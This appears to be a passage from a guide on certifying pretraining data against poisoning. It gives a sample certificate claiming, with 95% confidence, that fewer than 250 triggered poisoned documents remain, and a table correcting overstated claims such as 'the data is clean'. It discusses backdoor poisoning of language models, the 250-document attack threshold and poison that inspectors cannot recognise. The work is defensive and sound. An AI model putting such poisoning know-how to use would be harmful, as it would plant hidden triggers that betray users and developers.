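| What we removed | Everything from suppliers 12 and 31: 80 known poisoned documents and 499,920 others, in shards 276–300 and 751–775. |
| Claim | We are 95% confident that fewer than 250 poisoned documents of the kinds covered remain. |
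| Kinds of poison covered | Documents that contain a trigger and that our inspectors can recognise at least as easily as our test documents, which imitated technical notes with harmful commands. |
| Kinds not covered | Poison that looks harmless one document at a time, including hidden traits in text written by a model. |
| Basis for *m* = 250 | Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Their attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. They tested nothing in between. |
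| Inspector sensitivity | At least 39.8%. Inspectors flagged and confirmed 50 of 100 test documents hidden in the sample. We assume that their misses are independent. |
| Sample | 350,000 documents, which we drew at random after fixing the contents of version 3. Inspectors confirmed no poison. |
| Allowance for error | 2.5% for the sensitivity estimate and 2.5% for the sample. |
| Approved use | Pretraining from random parameters. This certificate does not cover fine-tuning, where fewer poisoned documents can do harm. |
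| Void if | The root no longer matches; anyone adds data; new research shows that fewer than 250 documents can do harm; or we learn that the inspectors knew which documents were tests. |
| Suspended if | Anyone finds a poisoned document in version 3, or a supplier reports a break-in. We will trace the source before anyone trains on the data again. |

The value of *m* depends on a single set of experiments. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives 250, but it describes the same tests, so it isn't independent support.

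Finding one poisoned document would be a reason to stop, even though it wouldn't disprove the claim, which allows for as many as 249. The document might lead the inspectors to a compromised supplier or reveal a kind of poison that they can't usually recognise.

If the developer then sets aside that supplier's documents, it can issue a new certificate without drawing another sample, because if the whole dataset has fewer than 250 poisoned documents, so does any part of it. The developer only has to calculate a new root and list what it removed. This doesn't work for adding data, since the new documents could bring the total to 250 or more.

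### Three statements that promise too much

After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the hosting company Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public datasets but described its software as "verified clean" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The second claim is much stronger, though readers could easily confuse the two. The company didn't describe the checks behind either.

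The corrections below use the model certificate's figures. The last one also assumes that the developer has checked every document against its supplier's hashes.

| Common statement | What is wrong with it | Corrected statement |
|---|---|---|
| "The remaining data is clean." | As many as 249 poisoned documents could remain, along with any number that inspectors can't recognise. | "We are 95% confident that fewer than 250 poisoned documents of the kinds listed remain." |
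| "There is a 95% chance that the data is safe." | The 95% is how often the checks would catch a bad dataset, not the chance that this one is safe. | "If 250 or more such documents had remained, our checks would have exposed them at least 95% of the time." |
| "We found no evidence of tampering." | Readers can't tell how hard anyone looked, and a supplier can send poison without tampering with anything afterwards. | "Every document matches the hash its supplier took before delivery. This does not rule out poison that the supplier sent." |

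The second mistake can make a large difference. If the developer believed before sampling that there was a 5% chance of 250 or more recognisable poisoned documents, a clean sample lowers that chance to about 0.3%. If it had believed the chance was 90%, the same sample would lower it only to about 31%.
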